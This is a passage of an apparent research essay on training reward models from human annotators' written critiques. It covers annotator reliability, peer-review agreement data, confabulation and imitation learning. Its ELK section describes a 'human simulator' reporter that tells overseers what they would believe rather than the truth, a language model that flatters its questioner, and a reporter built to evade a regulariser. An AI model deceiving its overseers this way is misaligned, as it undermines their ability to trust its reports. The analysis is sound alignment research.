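If all eight attempts disagree with the annotator, they all earn 0, and GRPO leaves the model unchanged. When the annotator is wrong, this avoids training the model toward her mistake. EnGRICH's second attempts can remove that protection, because training reinforces any new attempt that reaches her verdict. The prompt for a second attempt instructs the model to check each rubric point against the answers before using it, but EnGRICH scores the new critique against the same rubric, so a model that rightly rejects a false point loses some reward. Second attempts still raised average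 benchmark scores, so they probably helped more often than they did harm.

### Reporting faults or predicting the annotator

A model can get a high matching score either by looking for faults and reporting what it finds or by predicting what the annotator would write. *Eliciting latent knowledge* contains the most detailed argument about this difference. Christiano and colleagues use a system that predicts camera footage to guard a diamond, and they add a reporter that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People train the reporter on situations they understand and hope it will also answer truthfully in situations they don't.

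"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes two reporters that could result. The direct translator puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

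Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so they get the same score. If the labelers make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces those mistakes. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates the result with a language model that tells its questioner whatever he is most likely to believe. It assures him that it is honest, and when he asks for a superintelligent insight, it blames all problems on his outgroup.

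The reward model that reports the subgroup error corresponds to the direct translator, and one that predicts the annotator's four reasons corresponds to the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the labels are correct, so their two reporters agree throughout training and diverge only later. But in rationale supervision, the two policies already diverge during training whenever the annotator overlooks or misstates something.

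The table shows which policy gains from this. If the annotator only overlooks faults, reporting them doesn't lower the score under EnGRICH and usually doesn't under RM-NLHF. Under the rationale reward, it does unless the model puts them last. If she misstates something, predicting what she would say scores higher under the rationale reward and EnGRICH, though RM-NLHF's threshold may hide the difference. On comparisons without human critiques, MetaRM stands in for the annotators, so a simulation of them scores the reward model.

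Christiano's *Against mimicry* describes a form of imitation in which a model only has to resemble the person in the respects that a rater scores. EnGRICH's verifier ignores extra points, so it can score a critique that improves on the annotator's as a perfect match, whereas average precision may give the same critique a low score.

The papers also instruct their reward models differently. Wang, Liu and colleagues prompt theirs to predict which answer human experts will favour, which is asking for a human simulator. RM-NLHF and EnGRICH prompt theirs to act as an impartial judge. It's unclear how much the wording matters, since either way the model is rewarded for agreeing with people.

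### What favours each policy

A model can raise its score by predicting the annotator only if she is predictable. Her random slips are hard to predict, and training on many annotators tends to average them out, but a model can learn which faults nearly all annotators miss. Suppose that, when these faults are present, nine in ten annotators mention a wrong dose and one in ten mentions uncorrected subgroup tests. To maximise expected average precision, the model should put the dose first, even if the subgroup error does more damage. It should still include the subgroup error lower down, because adding a reason at the end of the list can't lower the score and might raise it. So the best policy under this reward is to find every fault and rank them by how likely the annotator is to mention them. A person who read the whole list would learn about every fault, but in an order that reflects what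 annotators usually notice.

There are also reasons to expect honest reporting. The predictor must already understand the situation to forecast the footage, and Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that the most natural way to answer questions is to translate that understanding directly. Similarly, a reward model that predicts an annotator's list of faults must find most of the faults on it and also work out which others she would miss.

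Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce. They reject a training method as soon as they find one plausible way for it to fail, because they want methods that still work for AI systems far more capable than people. Their argument therefore shows that a human simulator can get a good score, but not how often training produces one.

Their example assumes that both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. Real neural networks are much messier, so one might object that the example is too tidy. They reply that a method that works on messy systems should also work on this simple one, and that messiness is unlikely to make honesty easier to train.

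The results for the rationale reward fit a mixture of the two policies. Training brought the model's reasons closer to those of HelpSteer3's annotators, but barely closer to those of the annotators who judged creative writing. The model may have learned to predict the first group in particular, though the change of subject could also explain the difference. The gains on JudgeBench are harder to explain by prediction alone, because the right answers there don't depend on annotators' opinions.

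### Attempts to rule out the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues tried to design training data on which the human simulator would fail. In one proposal, a person operates the diamond's security system, tries to fool the people watching and then labels what really happened. Suppose there are a hundred ways to hack the camera. The operator thinks of three and uses one of them. An observer checks for three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gives a wrong answer and loses reward.

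The same idea could work for critiques. A statistician could plant a subgroup error in a summary, and training could then score critiques against the statistician's list of errors. A model that predicted ordinary annotators' critiques would miss the error.

Christiano and colleagues found that a reporter could get around their own proposal by reasoning in human terms, but more thoroughly than any one person, and checking all hundred hacks. It would pass the training and fail only when the tampering relied on something people don't understand, such as an unknown physical effect in the camera's transistors. For critiques, this failure is much milder. Statistics textbooks cover subgroup errors, so a model that found every fault an unhurried expert could understand would be far better than the annotator. The human-simulator problem is most immediate when the model simulates an ordinary annotator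 with limited time.

Another proposal is to use AI assistants to widen human understanding until people can label the harder cases. In the worst case, this might take too much training. A system that explains why a protein folds as it does could need much more training than one that only predicts the fold, so the predictor might keep making predictions that people and their assistants could not explain. A more speculative proposal has people adopt whatever picture of the world gives the best predictions. But that picture might not include familiar concepts such as "diamond", in which case people could no longer use it to answer the question they care about.

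They concluded that better data would not be enough in the worst case, and that training would also need a regulariser, an extra term in the objective that favours the direct translator over the human simulator when both fit the data equally well. The Alignment Research Center, where they developed the problem, later held a contest for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* discusses the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same, while a direct translator's answers change with what really happened. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible given the footage, then answers as if that situation were real. Its answers vary as much as the regulariser requires, but they still don't depend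 on whether the diamond is there.

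## How reliable are human rationales as a standard?

Wang, Liu and colleagues based their case for human annotation on a test of 19 models, in which even the best recovered only about 40% of the annotators' reasons. But we can't tell whether 40% is low without knowing how many of those reasons a new human annotator would recover. The models are far behind if a person would recover 80%, but the best model is ahead if a person would recover 30%.

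Their results don't include a human score, but the way they built the test suggests that people would score well below 100%. For each comparison, GPT-5 combined the comments of three annotators into one list, leaving out praise, vague remarks and points on which the annotators contradicted each other. The lists contain 4.37 faults on average. Suppose three annotators each name two faults in the drug-trial summaries that the others miss. The merged list has six faults, so each annotator would score 33% on a list she helped to write. Someone who hadn't contributed to it would probably score lower.

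Wang, Liu and colleagues found that the score barely changed when they used a stronger model as the grader, and that the models ranked in a similar order on creative-writing comparisons with different annotators. So the test ranks models consistently, but it can't measure how much of the missing 60% is due to the models.

HelpSteer3, which supplied the comparisons, doesn't establish how reliable human rationales are. Wang, Zeng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 between its annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they calculated this from the annotators' ratings of how much better one answer was, after removing outlying ratings. They give only a keyword count for the written justifications, about 49% of which contain a word related to correctness, such as "accurate" or "wrong". Two annotators who both write "inaccurate" may still have different errors in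 mind.

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same data, comes closest to measuring how often annotators share reasons. It used a language model to turn annotators' longer comments into about 1.2 million short principles, such as accuracy of information or readability of code, each marked as met or not met. It kept a principle only if all the other annotators had given one with nearly the same meaning, which left about 100,000, or 8%. That figure understates agreement because the filter was deliberately strict and earlier filters had already removed some principles. In one respect, though, it overstates agreement, since two annotators who both mention clarity may be complaining about different sentences.

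The raw comments would allow a fairer test. Researchers could set aside one annotator's comments, merge those of the other two, and grade the first annotator's comments against the merged set with the same prompt used to grade the models.

### How often two reviewers make the same point

Scientific peer review offers better evidence, because several experts independently criticise the same paper. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, had GPT-4 comment on thousands of papers that people had already reviewed. An automated pipeline split the comments into points and matched those that raised the same issue. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, made a similar comparison with three much newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro). They also had 45 scientists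 spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms.

| Study | Papers | Overlap between two people | Overlap between AI and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 3,096 in Nature journals | 28.58% | 30.85% |
| Liang and colleagues | 1,709 at ICLR, an AI conference | 35.25% | 39.23% |
| Kim and colleagues | 82 in Nature journals | 25.8% | 27.1% |

In all three rows, the AI reviewer agreed with a human reviewer about as often as another human did. Remarks that suit any paper can't explain this, because when Liang and colleagues swapped GPT-4's comments between similar papers in the same journal, the overlap fell from 30.85% to 0.43%.

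Liang and colleagues report the share of GPT-4's points that a given reviewer also made, whereas Kim and colleagues report the share of a reviewer's points that the AI also made. Kim and colleagues' measure is closer to rationale consistency. The AI models in their study could make at most five points and averaged 4.2, while the human reviews averaged 8.8, so the models matched human coverage with about half as many points.

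The 40% figure is not obviously low compared with these. But a scientific paper gives reviewers far more to criticise than a chatbot's answer does, so two people judging a short answer would probably agree more often. Measured agreement also depends on what counts as the same point. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) matches two criticisms only if they state the same problem with the same part of the paper. By that rule, two ICLR reviewers in 2023 who each made about seven criticisms had an average of only 0.49 criticisms in common, or roughly 7%. Liang and colleagues' looser matching gave 35% for reviews from around the same time. A human baseline for the 19 models would therefore have to use the same matching rule that was applied to the models.

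Agreement was also lower on better papers. Two ICLR reviewers had 43.80% of their points in common on rejected papers but 23.54% on the few accepted papers chosen for talks. For GPT-4 and a human reviewer, the figures were 47.09% and 30.63%. Liang and colleagues suggest that rejected papers have more obvious flaws, which everyone finds. If the same holds for AI answers, human critiques will become less consistent as the answers get better, and a given score for matching those critiques will be harder to interpret.

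Human criticisms can also be wrong. In Kim and colleagues' study, scientists chose a best and a worst human reviewer for each paper. They judged 92.3% of the best reviewers' criticisms correct, compared with 79.1% of the worst reviewers'. These rates are approximate, since two scientists who judged the same criticism agreed on its correctness only 86% of the time. But they suggest that about one in ten criticisms in a training set of expert critiques may well be false.

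The points that people miss are more of a problem for matching scores, which give them no credit and sometimes penalise them. About 26% of the AI models' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review of the same paper. The scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, almost the same as the 84.4% for criticisms that a person had also made. They rated somewhat fewer highly significant, 57.6% against 63.5%.

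### Noise, values and things people notice

Annotators can give different reasons because one of them made a mistake. An annotator who misreads the dose in the trial report might read it correctly the next day. If annotators make such mistakes independently, asking several of them and discarding points the others reject will remove most of these mistakes.

Annotators can also want different things from an answer. Two annotators may agree that one summary leaves out a side effect, yet one of them may still prefer it because a patient could understand it. Asking more people won't resolve this disagreement. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) treats such disagreement as information, because annotators face real trade-offs, such as the one between safety and other qualities. Its AI judges learn to predict how people's preferences divide rather than a single correct verdict.

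Annotators can also differ because they notice different real faults in a summary. If one points out a problem with the dose and another a problem with the trial's duration, neither is wrong, and they may want the same things from the summary. It makes sense to merge their lists, because a majority vote would discard every fault that only one person had found.

Verdicts alone can't show whether people reasoned alike. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators explained their choices, and the researchers sorted the explanations into eight types of reasoning. On a scale where 1 means identical types, the overlap on one dataset was 0.62 when all four annotators chose the same label and 0.60 when they split two against two, so their reasoning was hardly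 more alike when they agreed on the label. On another dataset the difference was larger, 0.76 against 0.56.

People can also give the same reason for different verdicts. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes an annotator who judged a text version and a picture version of the same item. Both explanations concerned whether the scene could be placed in Colorado, but the label changed from neutral to contradiction. The annotator made the same observation each time but applied a different threshold for contradiction.

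HelpSteer3's disagreement filters handle mistakes and conflicts of value better than oversights, because no filter can add a fault that all three annotators missed. Peer review suggests that there may be many such faults. At ICLR in 2026, the average review made 7.2 criticisms, and a third review of a paper added 6.12, or about 85%, that neither of the first two had made. A chatbot's answer has fewer faults to find than a paper, but three annotators who wrote a few sentences each are unlikely to have listed them all.

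### Are these the reasons people judged by?

People's stated reasons for a judgment may differ from what caused it. *Stranger than Fiction* describes an experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked people to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and almost everyone denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it. Psychologists call such sincere but mistaken explanations confabulation.

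Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) then tested whether giving reasons changes the judgment itself. In *Thinking Too Much*, they had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams, which trained tasters had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th in a consumer magazine's test. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the rest wrote about something unrelated. The average correlation between the students' ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.11 for those who had analysed their reasons and 0.55 for those who hadn't. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people who search for reasons find ones that are easy to put into words, then adjust their opinion to fit.

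Both results have met objections. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argued that the shoppers may have described their reasons correctly. Someone who inspects the stockings from left to right, and prefers the latest pair unless it looks worse, will choose the pair on the right while judging by quality alone. The jam study was small, and it isn't clear that students ought to like what experts like. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* describes a continuing split in psychology between Nisbett and Wilson's view and research traditions that credit people with much more knowledge of how they choose.

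Even an accurate explanation doesn't prove that someone observed her own thinking. As *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* points out, people have everyday theories about how minds work and can infer their reasons from those. An annotator who says she chose an answer for its accuracy may be right only because she knows that accurate answers are usually better.

Annotators' justifications may have a similar gap. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which analyses an earlier NVIDIA dataset, reports that only 5.9% of justifications mention style and 1.4% mention features related to sycophancy, such as agreement with the user. Earlier research had found that both substantially influence people's judgments. The paper attributes the low percentages to its guidelines, which told annotators to focus on substance. That may be right, but annotators who know they should judge substance may also write about it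 when style has swayed them. The justifications alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Researchers can test whether people's stated reasons match what influenced their judgments by changing something that shouldn't matter. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people which of two passages better fitted a literary style. Swapping the labels that said whether a person or an AI had written each passage moved their choices by 13.7 percentage points. The participants didn't give reasons, so the experiment can't show whether they would have mentioned the label. AI judges did give reasons, and swapping the labels often changed which passage those reasons favoured. This happened in 30% of the cases where a model discussed whether a passage obeyed the rules of the style under both labellings, and in 9% of the cases where it discussed clarity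 under both.

How much confabulation matters for rationale supervision depends on whether the reasons are used to explain the annotator's judgment or to assess the output. An annotator may say she rejected a summary because it gives the wrong dose, when its layout was what put her off. If the dose is in fact wrong, a reward model can still learn from her to check doses. In the stockings experiment, by contrast, the pairs were identical, so any claim that one had better fabric was false. Confabulation does the most damage where nobody can check the claim, as with tone or style. False reasons are easier to catch on code and factual questions.

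Confabulation has a subtler effect on how much weight each reason gets. If an annotator chose a summary because of its layout but mentions only the dose and the duration, a model trained on her reasons learns to look for real faults but learns the wrong explanation for her choice. This makes the model worse at predicting her choices but may make it better at judging summaries, since her explanation is then a better guide to quality than her choice.

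HelpSteer3's annotators wrote a justification for every verdict, and the jam result suggests that this may have changed some verdicts. But Wang, Liu and colleagues think that having to give reasons makes annotators more careful. The two claims may hold for different tasks. Few people can describe the taste of jam well, but an annotator who has to say what is wrong with a program will probably read it more closely.

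### Some rationales contain very little

The quality of written reasons also depends heavily on what researchers ask for. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) compared two sets of crowd-written explanations for the answers to common-sense questions. According to its summary, 88% of the explanations in ECQA gave useful background information, compared with only 7% in CoS-E. ECQA was far ahead each time, but the size of the gap varied with the method. When raters judged the explanations directly, the figures were 85.8% and 30.0%. When one of the researchers checked 1,221 CoS-E explanations by hand, about 11.5% gave useful background.

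Many CoS-E explanations are nearly empty. One reads "This word is most relevant". Another, meant to explain why a cheap book would be found in a discount store, reads "discount shop retail shop". Crowd workers wrote the explanations in both CoS-E and ECQA, so using crowd workers can't account for the difference between them. ECQA asked for much more, including an explanation of why each wrong option was wrong.

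HelpSteer3 is closer to ECQA in this respect. Its guidelines forbid vague statements, and Wang, Liu and colleagues excluded comparisons with fewer than three or more than seven points from their test, because lists that short or long often came from poor feedback. This raises the quality of the standard, but it means the 40% applies only to comparisons with three to seven points.

### When an AI wrote the "human" critique

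Bans on language models, like the one for HelpSteer3's annotators, are hard to enforce, and workers paid per task have a reason to ignore them. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33–46% of crowd workers on one summarising task had used a language model. The study was small and looked at a different kind of work. For written critiques, the best evidence again comes from peer review, where reviewers are experts who sign up to give their own opinion.

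*AI-Driven Review Systems* (Tyser, Segev et al., 2024) cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews for ICLR 2024 involved AI assistance. Gusev found that the overlap between two ICLR reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% to 21.3% between the 2026 and 2027 conferences. Each reviewer made slightly more criticisms, but the number of new ones added by a third review fell from 6.12 to 5.46.

A detector of AI-generated text links part of this rise to language models. In 2026 and 2027, two flagged reviews overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. To check whether shared wording merely made AI-written reviews easier to match, Gusev had a model polish older human reviews without changing their substance. This raised the overlap by only 0.5 percentage points. But the detector flagged 39.5% of the polished reviews, so a flag doesn't prove that an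 AI supplied the criticisms. The overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, perhaps because some AI use escapes detection.

Kim and colleagues found a likely cause when they compared reviewers. Pairs of criticisms from two AI models made the same point about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs from two people. When several reviewers consult AI models, they receive many of the same criticisms.

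If this spreads to preference annotation, agreement between annotators will rise, and so will the scores of models compared with them. Neither rise would be reliable evidence of progress, because the models would partly be matching other models. The human baseline that the 40% figure needs would also become harder to measure. The critiques might improve. An annotator whose AI assistant points out the uncorrected subgroup tests can add them to her list, and a reward model that finds the same error gets credit for it. But if her colleagues use the same assistant, they will also miss whatever it misses, and merging their lists will no longer fill those gaps.

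## Can an imitator outperform the people it imitates?

Psychologists showed around 1970 that an imperfect copy of a person can outperform her, using imitators that only multiplied and added. This refutes one argument for a strict limit, which is that a perfect copy is exactly as good as the person, so an imperfect copy must be worse.

### Formulas that beat the judges they copied

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. Each psychologist saw 11 scores from a personality questionnaire for each of 861 patients and rated how psychotic the patient seemed. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed the patients, so Goldberg could check the ratings against their diagnoses.

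Goldberg then fitted a formula to each psychologist, a weighted sum of the 11 scores that matched the psychologist's own ratings as closely as possible. The fitting did not use the diagnoses, yet 86% of the formulas predicted them better than the psychologists they imitated did. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. When he fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% still predicted better than their psychologists.

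The usual explanation is that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired or bored may rate the same scores differently from one day to the next, whereas a formula always gives the same rating. Goldberg used an equation that separates this inconsistency from the psychologist's underlying rule:

psychologist's accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

formula's accuracy = G × Re

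Re is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum of the scores, and G is how closely the psychologist's formula matches that sum. Rs is how well the formula predicts the psychologist's actual ratings. C is positive if the psychologist departs from the formula for good reasons, for example because she recognises an informative combination of scores.

On average, G was 0.68, Re 0.46, Rs 0.77 and C 0.08. The formula's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's departures from her own rule reduce this to 0.24, and her insight into combinations adds back about 0.05. So the formula loses some real knowledge, but it gains more by leaving out her errors. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) found a related problem among bail judges. They trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions and concluded that the judges seemed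 to treat noise as signal.

Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The average had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to it did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the formula had little left to remove. The best psychologist, at 0.39, did better than the typical formula. An imitator may therefore outperform the person it copies and still do worse than one of that person's colleagues.

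Later research mostly confirmed the effect. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 1,110 such formulas and 52 tasks, including weather forecasts and loan decisions. The formulas were more accurate than the people they imitated on 42 of the tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07. The gain was 0.12 over novices and only 0.03 over experts, as one might expect if experts are more consistent. But when Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error and similar problems, using slightly fewer studies, the gain was larger over experts than over novices. It's therefore unclear whether expertise makes the effect smaller.

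### What the formulas took from people

The psychologist Robyn Dawes wrote in 1971 that the formulas worked because people follow valid principles, but poorly. He withdrew this explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), writing "I was wrong". He had asked an assistant to generate 10,000 formulas with random weights for each of several prediction tasks. People chose only which scores to use and whether a higher value of each should raise or lower the prediction. The table shows the average correlations with the right answers.

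| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

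Random weights did about as well as weights copied from the judges, and equal weights did better on every task. The judges' ideas about how much each score should count apparently added very little, but their choice of what to look at mattered a lot because every formula depended on it. Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that people, and experts especially, are much better at selecting and coding information than at combining it.

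His best example is a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated several features and then rated overall severity. The overall rating had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. But a formula that combined the ratings of the separate features did predict survival.

This is encouraging for rationale supervision. An annotator's verdict is like the doctors' overall rating, and her reasons are like their ratings of the features, so the reasons may contain knowledge that is missing from the verdict. But the comparison is imperfect, because Einhorn's formula learned how much each feature mattered from actual survival times, while a reward model has only the annotators' verdicts to learn this from. Those verdicts may be the poorest part of what annotators produce.

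Dawes knew of one published study in which imitators did not outperform the people they imitated. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and formulas fitted to their judgments were right 72% of the time. Goldberg then rescaled some very unevenly distributed financial ratios and fitted the formulas again, and this time 72% of the formulas beat the officers they imitated. So whether an imitator outperforms a person can depend on how it represents the information, even when the person's judgments stay the same.

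### Independent errors and shared errors

A model that consistently copies one person avoids her random errors. A model that copies many people can also avoid the errors each of them makes consistently, if different people make different errors.

Suppose three annotators each compare the same two summaries of a drug trial. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

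0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, and with five annotators this rises to 83.7%. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would beat every annotator it learned from. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis studied this kind of repeated labelling in *Get Another Label?*. It became practical once crowd workers could supply imperfect labels cheaply. *Crowd Labeling* (2013) points out that extra annotators help more when each is right 70% of the time than when each is right 90%, because there are more errors to remove.

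Voting reduces accuracy when annotators are wrong more often than right. If each annotator is right 40% of the time, three annotators have a correct majority 35.2% of the time, and five only 31.7%. This may well happen with comparisons that are too hard for most annotators.

The calculation also assumes that the annotators' errors are independent. Suppose each annotator is still right 70% of the time, but a fifth of the comparisons depend on uncorrected subgroup tests, which all of them miss. They get all of those comparisons wrong and 87.5% of the others right. The majority is now correct 76.6% of the time with three annotators and 78.7% with five, and adding more cannot raise this above 80%.

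Agreement between annotators is misleading here. Two annotators with independent errors would agree 58% of the time, while two who share the blind spot would agree 82.5% of the time, partly because they make the same mistakes. A developer who saw only these rates would probably prefer the second group, although the accuracy of its majority vote has a lower ceiling.

Goldberg's paper quotes a version of this warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who wrote in 1965 that a formula fitted to several judges will reproduce any misconception the judges share. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model of hiring. An algorithm can remove the human biases in its training data only if the human decisions were noisy enough. If recruiters never interview a certain kind of applicant, the data can't show how such applicants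 would have done, but occasional interviews on a whim would supply that information.

### A chess program that beat its teachers

Language models imitate people by learning how likely each possible continuation of a text is. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when such a model can outperform all the people who produced its data. In their basic setting, several experts answer the same kinds of question, and the model learns the average of their answers. If one expert is right 60% of the time and another 80%, a model that samples from this average is right 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, a perfect imitator that samples in the ordinary way can't beat the best expert, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

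The result changes with the temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's choices are. At a low temperature the model almost always gives the answer it considers most likely, which amounts to a vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a single noisy expert who picks an answer at random with probability ρ and otherwise gives the best one. If Y is the set of possible answers and only one of them is best, then:

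P(best answer) = (1 − ρ) + ρ/|Y|

Suppose a chess player has 20 legal moves and ρ is 0.6. She plays the best move 43% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time. A model that imitates her exactly also plays the best move 43% of the time. Sampled at a low temperature, the model plays that move every time, even though she plays it less than half the time.

To test the theory, they trained small language models on records of human games from the website Lichess. The models saw only the moves and the results, not the rules or the board. One model learned from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a level of around 1500. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93%, so the first model was far stronger than anyone it had learned from.

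Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. A weak player may play reasonably well until one blunder, and since different players blunder in different ways, the most common move is often sound. With a lower temperature, the first model chose the best move in 30% of positions, up from 23%.

The third model's rating did not rise above 1500. Zhang and colleagues found that the stronger players' moves were less varied. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a noisy player rated 2000. Better players presumably lack an understanding that their peers also lack. Zhang and colleagues say they have evidence that the models remove errors, but no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

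Reward models can get the same benefit without a low temperature. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer summary A to summary B. A reward model that picks A 70% of the time will agree with a random annotator 58% of the time, whereas one that always picks A will agree 70% of the time. Training that rewards agreement therefore pushes the model towards the majority's choice. This is a good reason to expect reward models to beat individual annotators wherever the annotators' errors are independent.

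### Choosing the right expert and combining several

In a later paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions, which a vote can't correct. They describe two other ways an imitator can surpass its teachers, and test all three on invented facts about fictional people and places, which no language model could have known beforehand. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote the training text.

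In the test of error removal, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, yet a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. The experts' false beliefs were scattered over many wrong answers, so the true answer was still the most common one. When people compare two summaries, however, everyone who is wrong gives the same verdict, so the wrong verdict can be the most common one.

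The second route is to learn from the right expert for each question. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical ones, and a doctor the reverse. If each writes half the text on both subjects, a model that imitates the mixture is right 70% of the time, no better than either of them. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, the model is right 86% of the time on both. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts a and b, the model can beat both only if:

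average of (accuracy of a − accuracy of b) × (share of text by a − share of text by b) > 0

For an imitator to outperform the people it imitates, they must tend to write more about the questions they answer better. With enough simulated experts who wrote this way, the model came close to perfect accuracy even if each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

Combining different experts' knowledge is harder. One expert might know where someone was born, and another might know who the mayor of that town is, but nobody knows who the mayor of the person's birthplace is. Abreu and colleagues' model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it wrote out the intermediate fact first, its accuracy rose to more than 60%. Naming the town splits the question into two, each of which some expert can answer.

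In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023), the economist Tom Cunningham had already worked out a similar theory, which treats the answer to a question as a sum of contributions from its features. Suppose two people both know that a case with three features scores 10. One has seen that reversing the second feature lowers the score to 4, and the other that reversing the third lowers it to 8. Neither knows the score when both are reversed. A model that learns from both people can subtract 6 and 2 from 10 and answer 2. This works only because each person reported what they had observed. If both had also written down guesses about every other case, the model would learn something like the average of their beliefs and do worse than each person on the cases that person had seen.

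Cunningham distinguishes several standards for an imitator. It could beat the average person, the average of everyone's answers, or the best single person. The highest standard is to beat whoever is best on each question. A model can pass the lower standards by removing noise and drawing on specialists, but it can't pass the highest, because somebody could have given each of its answers.

To pass the highest standard, a model has to combine knowledge, as in the example with three features, or bring something of its own, perhaps better prior assumptions than people have. A model trained on astronomers' records could learn a cycle that no astronomer had noticed, and predict their next observations better than they could. Such prior knowledge may also help explain why strong language models can outperform the weaker models that supply their labels. The other possibility is tacit knowledge, which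 people use in their judgments but can't put into words. A reader may recognise a persuasive essay without being able to say what makes it persuasive. A model that has learned to predict her reactions can search many essays for the one she would find most persuasive, which she couldn't have written herself.

### Do written reasons meet these conditions?

Verdicts and reasons differ most in how errors cancel out. Everyone who judges a comparison has to give a verdict, so if one annotator misses a fault, the others can outweigh her vote. When annotators write reasons, one who misses a fault leaves it out. Suppose each annotator has an independent 30% chance of noticing the subgroup error and a 10% chance of misreading the dose and reporting an error that isn't there. The table shows how often each point would appear in a combined list.

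| How the lists are combined | Real subgroup error | False dose error |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Majority of three | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| Majority of five | 16.3% | 0.9% |
| Everything any of three mentions | 65.7% | 27.1% |
| Everything any of five mentions | 83.2% | 41.0% |

Voting discards real faults that few people notice, merging keeps mistakes, and adding annotators makes both problems worse. The low-temperature effect therefore carries over only partly from verdicts to critiques. A model that writes the most typical critique will be more reliable than the average annotator about obvious faults but less likely to mention an unusual one. To get the benefits of both voting and merging, someone or something has to check whether each point is true, rather than just count how many people made it.

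Written reasons seem better suited to the second route, in which each expert contributes what they know best. People on the internet mostly choose what to write about, but annotators must judge whatever they receive, and their verdicts count equally whether they understood the answers or guessed. They have some choice about what to discuss in their reasons. A biostatistician, for example, can write about the subgroup tests and leave the prose style to somebody else. But HelpSteer3's annotators had to write something about every comparison, even when they had nothing useful to say, though its qualification rules for science and code should have made that rarer.

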